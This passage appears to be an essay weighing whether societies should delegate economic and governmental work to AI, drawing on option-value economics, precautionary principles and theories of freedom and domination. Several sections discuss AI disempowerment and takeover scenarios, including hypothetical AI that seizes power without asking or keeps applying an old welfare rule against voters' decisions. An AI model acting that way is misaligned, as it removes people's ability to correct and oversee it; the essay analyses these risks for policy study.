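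There are two reasons why a better technology can warrant slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and faster growth moves more of the benefit into the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total. This result holds only if the potential damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

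In this model, unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments don't know enough to set such taxes, they could at least keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

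The timetable of 40 to 60 years deserves little weight, because the growth rates come from a 2023 forecast and Acemoglu and Lensman say the values that determine the best path are hugely uncertain. They also say that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse. The reasoning about the order of adoption is more reliable, since it depends only on a rough idea of which sectors could do the most harm and would be hardest to switch back.

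### Learning by doing

In that model, people learn at the same speed whether they use the technology or not. This assumption is important because the argument for waiting can fail if people learn only from use. Fisher and Hanemann compared an oil company, which usually has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, with a botanist, who can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. They thought most environmental questions resembled the botanist's.

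AI raises questions of both kinds. Before anyone depends on a system, engineers can test whether it applies a new welfare rule correctly. It is much harder to test in advance whether officials will still understand the rules after ten years of signing what the system produces.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner cannot discover the harm in that period without some adoption.

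If adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to adopt faster. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally weighted periods, but also causes harm of 3 in each period if it is harmful. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below one third. A planner who learns from use, and can withdraw the technology after the first period, should adopt it as long as the chance is below one half. When the chance is between one third and one half, the planner expects a loss in the first period but a larger gain in the second, because AI stays in use only if it proves harmless.

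If adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning through adoption depends on what the planner would have done without learning. A planner who was inclined to adopt AI everywhere has a reason to hold back, because harmful uses can't be undone. A planner who was inclined to reject AI may have a reason to try some of it, since good results could justify wider use. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", where people can discover harms without adopting the technology. Lab learning never gives a reason to speed up adoption, and it can justify delay when adoption is irreversible.

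Laboratory tests can miss harms that appear only when many people change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short run but has wider effects after its release. Many of the harms in *Gradual Disempowerment* are of this type. A trial in one ministry could show whether an AI system makes more errors than human staff, but not what happens to citizens' bargaining power when most of the economy and the state no longer need their labour, because that labour would still be needed during the trial.

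The delegation example shows that a cautious trial is very valuable when small failures reveal large ones, but nearly useless when the problem appears only at full scale. Suppose people hand over a tenth of the work as a pilot, cannot take that tenth back, and are certain to learn from it whether there is a problem. They gain 1 unit in the current decade and risk losing 10 units in the next, so the plan is worth 1 + 48 − 2 = 47, almost as much as learning for free. But if the chance of detecting a problem equals the share of work handed over, as it does in Gans's model, the pilot is worth only 30.8. The best plan is then to hand over three quarters of the work, which is worth 39.25, barely more than the 38 from handing over everything.

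Other economists also recommend limited trials. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an algorithm at once or test it in a restricted setting, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar conclusion for individual firms, finding that a pilot is better than waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves out harms to others, so the result is of little use for judging what is best for society as a whole.

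### When waiting closes options too

In the forest example, waiting keeps both options open, since a planner can preserve the forest today and still clear it tomorrow. In other decisions, acting and waiting can both have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they could not recover, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent.

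In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr analyse this conflict for pollution that builds up over time. Acting early commits a society to equipment it cannot resell, and acting late commits it to living with the accumulated pollution. When there is little uncertainty about how the pollution will build up, these two considerations favour opposite choices and no simple rule follows. When that uncertainty is large enough, the society should cut emissions immediately. Saphores and Carr contrast this with a result of Pindyck's, in which greater uncertainty about the future cost of pollution is a reason to delay the investment. To decide whether to act or wait, people therefore have to ask which step would be harder to undo and what they are uncertain about.

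Keeping control of AI also has irreversible downsides. Patients may die for lack of a treatment that faster use of AI would have found. A government that keeps its human caseworkers must go on training and paying them, and cannot recover the money if they turn out to be unnecessary. A rival may also delegate to AI first, gain a large lead and dictate terms to those who waited.

To include this danger in the worked example, suppose there is some chance that a rival becomes entrenched during the decade of waiting, and that people then get nothing from having waited. The value of keeping control falls from 48 to below 38 if that chance is more than about 21%. If the rival's dominance were as bad as a failed delegation, a loss of 100 units, a chance of about 7% would be enough.

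But anyone who uses this argument for speed should apply the same standard to delegation. A country that delegates to keep up with a rival may still lose to it, and may lose control of its own institutions as well. The danger from a rival is a reason to delegate only to the extent that delegating reduces that danger. An agreement between the rivals would also reduce it and let both keep the option of waiting.

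### A speed limit for a technology

In practice, there are usually options between full delegation and none. Governments could let AI spread at a rate that depends on what they learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this, with learning that comes both from using the technology and from the passage of time. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more eager than the rest of society to scale up, because it either gains more from success or suffers less from harm.

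Koh and Sanguanmoo study a rule they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale of the technology and raises the cap as time passes and evidence comes in. At each date, it sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it.

Their first theorem is that no other rule, including a tax or a fixed ceiling, gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm might learn and however eager it is within the model. If the firm stops short of the limit, it must either have learned something that would make society want to stop too, since it is more eager than society, or want to keep its own option to stay small. The regulator benefits in both cases. If the firm wants to go faster than society would like, the limit stops it.

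The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A rule can look sensible in advance but give the regulator a reason to abandon it once the firm has responded. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator such a reason.

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), helps explain why the limit must be firm. It considers harms that arrive suddenly and on a large scale, such as a pandemic or a market crash. As long as nothing goes wrong, a developer can become slightly more optimistic at each stage, just enough to justify continuing where a regulator with the same information would have stopped. A simple tax on development may not stop the developer, and in the worst case the loss to society has no upper bound.

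Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a speed limit gives people time to develop ways of reducing the harm. That could be important for steering, since courts and legislatures adapt slowly. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is weaker evidence against a pause than it seems. Insuring a house that never burns down is not necessarily a mistake, and whether a pause would have been worthwhile likewise depends on what people could reasonably believe in 2023.

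### Payoffs, probabilities and a chooser

The worked example gives a definite answer because its numbers are assumed, and different numbers can reverse it. If a failed delegation meant a loss of less than 50 units instead of 100, people should delegate immediately. The size of that loss depends partly on how much people would mind living under institutions they can't change, and they disagree about that. Scoring continued control as zero is a similar judgment, though a less obvious one. Someone who values having a say for its own sake would subtract something from every outcome in which people delegate, including those in which the AI serves them well.

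The value of keeping an option open is hard to measure even for a forest or a lake, and it is probably at least as hard to measure for a society's control over its future. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the compensation people implicitly wanted for deciding now, rather than waiting a year to learn more, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

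The probabilities are no easier to agree on. With the other numbers unchanged, people should wait if the chance that delegation fails is above 10% and delegate if it is lower. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on the worst risks from AI, in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. If one person puts the chance at 0.3% and another at 30%, they can accept every step of the calculation and still recommend opposite policies. Waiting may produce better estimates, but people need some estimate to decide whether to wait, unless they can justify a choice without probabilities.

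The calculation also applies only when a single chooser receives all the benefits and bears all the losses. Suppose a company would receive every benefit in the example but bear only a tenth of the harm. Delegating now would be worth 56 to the company and waiting only 48, although waiting is better for the country. Adding up everyone's gains and losses would correct the calculation, but people would first have to agree on how to weigh a shareholder's profit against a claimant's lost say over the law.

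Economic models usually handle this by assuming a planner or regulator who acts for everyone. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can still enforce its limit however far the technology has spread. A society that is losing its ability to steer cannot rely on such enforcement. A government that depends on AI companies for taxes and advice may no longer be able to stop by the time it learns that it should.

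It's possible that no one ever makes the decision as a whole. Suppose a ministry hands over its claims processing to AI, a bank its lending and a newspaper its editing. Each could undo its own step fairly easily while the others still employed people who knew how to do such work. Once all of them have delegated, those people are gone and reversal is much harder for everyone. A society could thus take the gamble worth 38 without anyone having compared it with the 48 from waiting.

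## The precautionary argument for guarding against irreversible loss

The economic case for keeping control depends on two things people may not have: an estimate of how likely delegation is to fail, and a prospect of learning more before they decide. In the worked example, people who will learn nothing do better on average to delegate at once. A precautionary argument requires neither. On this view, people should guard against a terrible and permanent loss because it is a serious possibility, even if nobody can put a probability on it now or later. Decision theorists call it risk when people know the probabilities, uncertainty when they know only the possible outcomes, and ignorance when they don't know even all the possible outcomes. Precautionary arguments apply mainly to uncertainty and ignorance.

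The best-known official wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, for which "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective preventive measures. The rule is modest because it removes one excuse for delay without requiring any particular action.

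A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further than the Rio wording at the Wingspread conference in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, their statement recommends precautionary measures even when cause and effect are not fully established scientifically, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A ministry that wanted to hand its welfare law to AI would then have to show beforehand, to some reasonable standard, that people could take the work back. The Rio wording would only stop the ministry from answering its critics by saying that the harm was unproven.

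The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that states must therefore act to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. Their argument applies less well to people losing their say over a society, because it relies on the human right to life and people can survive that loss.

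### Sunstein's irreversible harm principle

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a version of the precautionary principle for irreversible harms. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, he advises them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. For climate change, this could mean modest emissions cuts now, so that stopping or slowing the warming costs less if it turns out to be severe. For steering, it could mean paying to train welfare lawyers whom the country may never need.

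Despite its name, Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle largely restates the option value argument. Regulators can apply it without exact probabilities, but its benefit still comes from letting them act on what they learn later.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, also considers a reason to delay precautions. Later generations will almost certainly be richer and more knowledgeable, so they may be better placed to deal with the problems of their time. This reason is weaker for a loss of control than for most harms, because wealth and knowledge will help later generations only if they can still use them.

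### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

An argument that works without learning needs a different rule. The usual candidate is maximin, which tells people to compare the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the choice between permanent delegation and permanent human control looks like this:

| | AI serves people well | AI serves people badly |
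|---|---|---|
| Delegate permanently now | 70 | −90 |
| Keep control forever | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours keeping control, because the worst outcome of keeping control is 0 and the worst outcome of delegating is −90. The result doesn't depend on how likely the bad case is or on whether anyone will ever find out. By contrast, someone who maximises expected value would delegate if the chance of failure was below about 44%.

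As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a large possible gain to avoid a trivial loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 to use maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. The decision-makers must have little or no reliable knowledge of the probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options it rejects must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and all the outcomes considered must be realistic.

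Gardiner's rule requires a probability that is hard to estimate, and the probability of losing steering roughly meets that condition. No society has yet handed most of its economy and government to AI, so there are no past cases to count, and expert estimates of the worst risks from AI differ widely. But a ministry can often measure how many claims a particular system gets wrong, and then weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. The condition therefore holds for the combined effect of many handovers but often fails for a single one. This makes the rule awkward to apply, because officials usually decide on handovers one at a time.

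Whether the danger counts as realistic depends on how much evidence people demand. David Resnik, who defends a similar principle, accepts grounds such as coherence, analogy and precedent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers a coherent mechanism and an analogy with states that depend on oil revenue, though there is no precedent for the final outcome it describes. This is probably enough to treat the loss as more than a logical possibility.

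Almost everyone would find a society unacceptable if its people could no longer feed themselves or resist abuse. The milder scenario, in which people stay rich while machines direct nearly all economic activity, is harder to classify. Anyone who judges a society by its living standards will find it acceptable, so Gardiner's rule doesn't apply for them, but it does for people who object to losing control itself or who doubt that the comfort will last once people have no power to secure it.

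The condition about further gains is the hardest to meet. People in a rich country with decent public offices may not care much about faster claims processing, but a patient whose disease AI might help cure cares a great deal, and so do people in a country with few doctors. Sunstein similarly warns that the poorest may bear most of the burden of keeping options open. Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, the patient's interest in a cure would not block the rule, but only because the reading already assumes that losing control is worse than going without the cure.

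Gardiner's rule therefore suits some choices much better than others. In one version of the imagined country, the government signs a contract with a clause that gives the operator of its welfare system the final say over amendments five years later. By accepting the clause, the country could permanently lose control of its welfare law. It would give up little by refusing, since it could have nearly all the system's benefits anyway. Maximin is a good argument for refusing such clauses, but not for avoiding AI in government altogether.

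Minimax regret, unlike maximin, takes some account of what people give up. It compares each result with the best that people could have achieved in the same circumstances, and favours the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the table, delegating could leave people 90 units short and keeping control could leave them 70 short, so the rule still favours keeping control. If successful delegation were worth 100 units instead of 70, it would favour delegating, whereas the choice under maximin would not change.

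Philosophers also disagree about what justifies this caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule matches people's intuitions in the central environmental cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) concludes that aversion to risk is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities, and that worst cases can get extra weight without getting all of it. If so, precaution can make sense even when people know the odds. For example, someone could accept the 20% chance of failure in the worked example but score delegation by a weighted combination of its average value (38) and its worst outcome (−90). Keeping control then scores higher once the worst outcome gets about 30% of the weight.

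### Collingridge's dilemma

Even maximin requires a list of possible outcomes. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) deals with the harder case in which nobody can write that list. It gives the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. The larger social effects of cars were too hard to predict at the time to justify restricting their use.

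Collingridge concluded that people who try to control a technology face a dilemma. Early on, they could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, so much else has adapted to the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge had little faith that better prediction would resolve the dilemma. The alternative is to remain able to change the technology after it has spread. People who can't foresee the effects of a decision should therefore prefer options that are easy to correct, do little damage if they fail and leave other choices open. For welfare law, a two-year contract is easier to correct than a twenty-year one. A system that handles only new claims does less damage if it fails than one that handles them all. Keeping records that people can read lets the country change supplier or return to human staff.

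None of this advice requires probabilities, or even an idea of what might go wrong, but it depends on people noticing their mistakes and being able to correct them.

American environmental law already offers a partial answer to the dilemma. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it, although they don't have to act on the findings. Sunstein describes a 1989 case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that courts should consider officials' reluctance to abandon a nearly complete project. A late study may change nothing, so a court may need to stop work until the study is finished. Before a ministry delegates any work to AI, legislators could similarly require it to publish how it would take the work back and what that would cost.

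### Every act is irreversible in some sense

A principle that guards against irreversible losses has to exclude most of them, because time runs in one direction. As Sunstein points out, someone who plays tennis instead of working can't get that afternoon back, and a couple who divorce will still have been married. Similarly, a minister who repeals a rule will still have signed it. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends partly on how people describe it.

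Sunstein also suggests that irreversibility is a matter of degree, and refers readers to a 2007 paper on the concept by the philosopher Neil Manson. Permanence alone does not justify special care, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but does not call for a precautionary principle. On this account, irreversibility mainly makes an already serious harm worse.

To give the word "irreversible" a more distinctive meaning, Sunstein separates two ideas. The first is option value, which comes from economics. The second comes from environmental ethics and holds that some losses are irreversible because nothing can replace what is lost. People don't regard a species of tiger as equivalent to a sum of money, even if there is a limit to what they would pay to save it.

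These ideas can lead to different judgments about a loss of steering. Suppose people lose their say for thirty years and then regain it with most of their choices intact. In economic terms, much of the loss was reversible. But if having a say over one's society has no substitute, people who died during those thirty years lost something nobody can give back to them.

### Precaution on both sides of a choice

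Acting and refraining can both lead to permanent losses. Sunstein gives the example of countries that replace fossil fuels with nuclear power, which also carries irreversible risks. American courts faced the same problem when deciding whether to block the use of a logging road, because a ban could have stopped workers from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. Keeping control of AI carries similar dangers, because patients could go untreated or a rival could become dominant.

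Manson objected in 2002 to the idea that people must prevent any possible catastrophe, however unlikely, on the grounds that the precaution could always cause a catastrophe itself. For example, an international agency with enough power to stop dangerous AI might one day use that power to rule. A non-zero risk of disaster therefore can't be sufficient reason for precaution, because otherwise people would have to both set up the agency and refuse to set it up.

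The philosopher Daniel Steel answers by rejecting any version of the precautionary principle that recommends against its own precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people first decide what harm they want to avoid, then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle gives consistent advice. This excludes far-fetched dangers. It may not settle the choice about AI, because stronger states have often dominated weaker ones, and there are more precedents for that danger than for a permanent loss of control to AI.

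### Ranking the means of correction first

One reply to both objections is to count only losses that are large and have no substitute. This excludes the lost afternoon and the tax-form error that would cost more to correct than to leave alone. It doesn't settle the harder choices, because a patient's death is also a grave loss that nothing can replace. A precautionary rule may therefore still forbid both delegating and refusing to delegate.

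A more ambitious reply is that losing the means of correction is worse than losing any single good. People who lose a forest can protect the forests that remain, and people who delay a medical technology can speed it up when they see the harm the delay is doing. But if they lose their steering capacity, they can no longer respond to mistakes of any kind. So when one option endangers a particular good and the other endangers people's ability to correct mistakes in general, they should protect that ability.

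Taken literally, the ranking is too strict, because it would require people to let any number of patients die rather than accept slight but permanent damage to a legislature's powers. A more plausible version gives the means of correction great but limited weight, and people would then have to decide how much. The ranking also gives no clear answer when both options endanger steering, as they may when a rival is close behind.

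People also sometimes have good reason to give up flexibility. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and constitutions, which stop later majorities from doing certain things. A society that banned AI systems with secret loyalties to a leader, and made the ban very hard to repeal, would be restricting its own choices to protect its ability to make them. Anyone who gives first priority to preserving the means of correction has to allow for such limits, which is easier if a determined majority could still remove them.

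The ranking depends on option value, since it assumes that people will notice later mistakes and act on them. If they never would, this argument would give no reason to put the means of correction ahead of a cure. The ranking lets people use the idea of option value without numbers. They can see that losing the means of correction would endanger many goods at once, even if they can't say which goods or how likely the damage is.

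Maximin doesn't depend on option value, because it doesn't rely on future learning. But in the severe scenario, where people end up destitute or abused, irreversibility matters only because it makes the worst outcome last longer. In the comfortable scenario, someone who expects the comfort to last can use maximin to argue against delegation only if they hold that losing control is unacceptable in itself.

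## The view that present control matters in itself

Some people think that losing control is unacceptable in itself, even if they would be comfortable without it. Suppose a foreign power governs a country honestly and competently, and has promised to leave in thirty years. The people there may be healthier and better housed than they would be under their own politicians. Many of them would still feel wronged, and telling them that their grandchildren will be able to vote would not help much. They object to having no say now, which neither good government nor a firm date for independence changes.

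Guardianship is similar on a smaller scale. A court might give a guardian control of a healthy adult's affairs for a year, and the guardian might manage the money better than the adult did. The adult has still lost the self-government that other adults keep. On this view, whoever takes self-government away from people wrongs them for as long as the loss lasts, even if those people will get it back and would have changed nothing in the meantime. This supports the current-control definition of misalignment.

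### Living under a power that people cannot check

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) contains the best-known modern version of this complaint. Pettit defines domination as being subject to a power that one cannot check, even if whoever holds it is kind. The usual example is a slave whose master never interferes. The slave may live much as a free person would, but the master could change his mind at any moment, and the slave could not stop him. Even a well-treated slave therefore has reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him.

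An AI system that ran a country's public offices well would still have power over people if nobody could overrule it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow wants people to avoid this kind of power even when it is unexercised. Bales adds that some AI systems might set up institutions to limit what other systems could do to humans, but people would depend on the systems that maintained those institutions.

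In one version of the imagined country, the welfare system no longer has human caseworkers but still follows the majority's wishes. If its operator could ignore the next vote and voters had no way to respond, the voters would already be dominated in Pettit's sense. Under the current-control definition, they would not yet have lost control, because their decisions still take effect. Someone who agrees with Pettit would want a stricter definition, under which people have steering capacity only if no one else can take it away at will.

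Carter (2021) doubts that Pettit's idea is stable. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work on political freedom, he asks whether the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, or whether the interference must have some real chance of happening. If it must have a real chance, Carter thinks Pettit's theory turns into the ordinary liberal view that people are unfree when others prevent them from acting. If mere possibility is enough, virtually everyone is unfree, since an army, for example, could always turn on the citizens it protects.

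A definition of misalignment based on domination has the same problem. If a society is misaligned whenever an AI system could conceivably override its people, then any society with very capable AI is misaligned, whatever safeguards it has. It makes more sense to ask how hard it would be for people to stop the system, but that is close to asking how hard the situation would be to reverse. A power that people could easily remove next week hardly dominates them, so domination and irreversibility overlap more than they first appear to.

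### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. The first is domination, which Bales defines as illegitimate power over others. Power over others can also be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides who plays and how hard the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Power is more likely to be illegitimate if its holder could use it against people's interests or without regard to them.

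AI could also incapacitate people by undermining their ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a good life. And it could disenfranchise humans, so that they lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

These harms can occur separately. A rich society may be disenfranchised without being incapacitated if machines control its economy. If AI companies bought up most of the farmland, people could go hungry without any machine giving them orders.

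None of the three requires permanence. Bales describes how disempowerment might end by itself, if an AI system controlled humans only while it needed their labour or was at risk from their interference, and left them alone once neither was true. How long the loss lasts still affects how bad it is, especially for disenfranchisement. Humanity might lose little of its long-run influence over thirty years in which AI systems made only minor decisions, but nearly all of it in a single year in which they settled who owned the solar system.

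Bales's categories give only limited support to the view that present control matters in itself, because Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad. Disenfranchisement also concerns humanity as a whole, so a world ruled by one human dictator would not count as disenfranchised, even though almost nobody in it would have a say. That world would, however, clearly lack steering capacity, which belongs to people collectively.

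### What people need in order to be in control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they add that success must not be guaranteed in advance. For example, someone who makes the sunrise a goal will see it achieved every morning, but they do not control the sunrise.

Control in this sense has four requirements, which the dispute over the carer's allowance illustrates. First, people must be able to set goals and replace them, as voters do when they decide that the allowance should cover neighbours. Second, they need a working control loop, in which someone checks whether the neighbours have been paid, decides what to do if they haven't, and does it. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A ministry with two lawyers, for example, probably can't rewrite hundreds of rules. Fourth, whoever or whatever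 carries out the work must have goals that fit the main one. An AI system that keeps applying its old rule about shared households fails this requirement.

People can meet all four conditions without supervising every detail. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who moves a flock with the help of a dog and controls the flock without controlling each sheep. A country can likewise control its welfare law while AI does nearly all the work. It can also control one goal and not another, for instance if its voters can change defence policy but not welfare policy.

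The ability to replace goals matters most for the dispute with the correction view. Chin and colleagues treat it as part of the ability to set goals, because people's circumstances and wishes change and some goals turn out to be unattainable. They also argue that a democratic society needs enough capacity to correct its own mistakes. A society may no longer count as a democracy if its elections are too far apart, or if nobody can remove a leader who threatens the system between elections.

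People who control their society today can therefore already correct it. The two views disagree only about whether control has any value apart from the corrections it allows, and about how much it matters if people have to wait to make those corrections.

The requirement about capacity also affects the earlier case of voters who keep every legal power but have lost any wish to use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do, and hold that control depends on the second. By that standard, these voters have lost control over any problem they would never act on, although they still have steering capacity, which requires only that they be able to act.

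### A society that never needs correcting

Two imaginary cases help separate the value of control from the value of correction. The first is the AI system described earlier, which always gives people what they would want after unlimited reflection, without waiting for instructions. Nobody would ever have reason to change what it does.

Anyone who thinks that control matters only because it allows correction must accept that people would have no grounds to complain about an infallible system, even one that had seized power without asking. Nobody could ever be sure a system was infallible, so in practice people should keep control. But that gives no reason to object to a system that really is infallible.

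People who value control in itself can say that something is missing, but they have to explain what. One possibility is that people no longer make any difference. Their goals come true whatever they do, so on the definition used by Chin and colleagues they don't control their society, just as they don't control the sunrise. *Freedom's values* (2022), by the political philosopher Pietro Intropi, explains why this might matter even when the outcome is good. If someone is unable to do wrong, their decision not to do wrong has no effect on what happens. Similarly, a people's decision to end child poverty contributes nothing if the AI would have ended it anyway.

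Good things may also improve people's lives less when someone else imposes them. *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* (Intropi, 2025) examines the theory that something good benefits people only if they also embrace it. Someone whose family locks them in a room for Christmas may come to hate gatherings that they would otherwise have enjoyed. However, Intropi treats this effect as a psychological generalisation with exceptions. For example, most people would be glad to be alive even if nobody allowed them to die.

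The Christmas guest might still enjoy the party if they wrongly believed the door was unlocked. Intropi answers that people usually know how free they are, and that a liberal theory of justice should assume the state doesn't deceive them about it. That assumption is less safe in a society that gets most of its information from AI. An infallible ruler could also allow for resentment by giving people only as much say as they needed to be happy with the results. The ruler would then have a reason to share control, but people would still have no claim to it.

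People who value control in itself must also decide how much of the AI's benefits they would give up for it. In the worked example about delegation, AI that serves people well is worth 70 units over two decades. Anyone who would refuse this AI even if it were certain to serve people well must value having a say at more than 35 units a decade. If those units represent cures for fatal diseases, refusing means letting some people die so that others can go on governing themselves. Someone can admit that control isn't worth those deaths and still think that people lose something real when they hand it over.

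### Thirty years without control

In the second case, people lose all control for thirty years but are certain to get it back, with every choice still open to them. The AI may make mistakes during that time, but the society can correct all of them later.

If the AI happens to make no mistakes, the correction view implies that people lose nothing by going thirty years without a say. This is hard to accept in the case of people who die before control returns. In a country of 50 million where 1% die each year, about 15 million people would die in that time.

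A supporter of the correction view could respond that even a temporary loss of control is serious, because a person who dies in the twentieth year never gets to correct the mistakes they lived under. But if we consider each life separately, almost any loss of control will be irreversible for somebody. That weakens the irreversibility-based definition, which is supposed to pick out the losses that a society can't recover from.

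People who value present control can answer more easily, because they can count all thirty years as a loss. Chin and colleagues take a similar view of a patient in a coma, who has lost all ability to set goals even if they may well recover. A country without control for thirty years also closely resembles one that holds an election every thirty years, which few people would call a democracy.

Very short losses of control are a problem for this view. Chin and colleagues also count a government as unable to set goals when a pandemic prevents it from meeting to pass laws. If this lasted three weeks, it would be odd to call the whole society misaligned. The current-control definition therefore needs a minimum duration, or its supporters have to accept that misalignment can be trivial.

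People who hold this view must also explain why a permanent loss of control would be worse than a temporary one. The simplest answer is that it lasts longer. But if every year without control counts equally, losing it for thirty years is as bad as a 5% chance of losing it for 600 years. A government that looked only 500 years ahead should then prefer a 5% risk of permanent loss to a certain loss of thirty years. Anyone who finds this reckless probably thinks that permanence makes a loss worse in some way besides its length. The correction view can explain why, because a people that will never regain control can never repair anything.

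It also matters who guarantees that control will return. If people can enforce the guarantee themselves, they have a check on the AI throughout and haven't lost all control. If they can rely only on the AI's good character, they are like a slave whose kind master has promised to free them. If they voted for the arrangement, the AI may be more like the basketball coach, though children born during the thirty years never agreed to it.

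### How much of control's value is option value

People who say that control matters in itself may mean only that it matters apart from any particular use they have in mind. Carter's (1999) *A Measure of Freedom* introduced a distinction between the specific and non-specific value of freedom. A freedom has specific value because of what it allows people to do. The freedom to see a doctor, for example, is valuable because treatment is. Freedom has non-specific value if having more of it is worth something whatever it allows people to do.

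Suppose voters in two countries are equally happy with their welfare law and want to make the same two changes next year. Voters in the first country can change any rule, while those in the second can make only those two changes. As far as anyone can tell today, control has the same specific value in both countries. If voters in the first country are still better off, their extra control must have non-specific value.

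They might be better off because the other country's voters may later want a third change. Intropi notes that arguments for the non-specific value of freedom often start from human ignorance and fallibility. Carter argues, for example, that nobody knows exactly what they will want in future, so having more freedom makes them more likely to be able to get it. This is essentially the option value argument. When people value control "as such", much of what they value may therefore be the chance to change their minds.

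The case of the infallible AI removes this chance from the comparison. Suppose people would give up 10% of their income to keep control of their society, but only 2% if they were sure that AI would never make a mistake. Four fifths of control's value to them would then be option value. A real survey might overstate the remaining fifth, because people may not fully believe in an infallible ruler, and their sense that something is missing may just be a healthy distrust of rulers.

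Intropi offers another reason to value freedom that doesn't depend on any particular use of it. If someone exercises when they could have stayed in bed, others have more reason to believe they want to exercise. Likewise, if voters keep an AI system they could dismiss, that is some evidence that it gives them what they want, whereas their silence is much weaker evidence if they can't dismiss it. This benefit of present control is important for anybody trying to test whether a society is aligned. But it matters because people might otherwise overlook a failure, so it belongs with the case for correction.

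### Standing as a self-governing people

The argument so far has treated control as something that benefits people. But people can also owe it to each other to leave one another free. *Freedom's values* distinguishes the idea that freedom is good for people from the idea that people should respect one another as beings who set their own purposes. The second idea doesn't depend on ignorance of the future, so a people could still be entitled to govern itself even if nearly all the benefit of control were option value.

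*The Symbolic Value of Freedom* (Intropi 2025) describes someone who loses the freedom to take part in a political meeting that a disability would have kept them from anyway. They lose nothing they could have used, but their exclusion can still be an affront to their status as a citizen. People ruled by an infallible AI without being asked could make a similar complaint. They would have no better policy to propose, but they could object that they had been treated as a people that needed a ruler. This is a good answer to the claim that control is valuable only as a means of correction.

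The complaint is less secure if it rests only on symbolism. Intropi also gives the example of the freedom to choose whom to marry, whose symbolic value can depend on how a culture understands marriage. If the symbolic value of self-government also depends on culture, people who grow up under AI administration may not find it insulting, and the complaint would then fade as the arrangement became more entrenched. An entitlement to self-government doesn't fade in this way, but its supporters must be willing to tell contented people that someone has wronged them.

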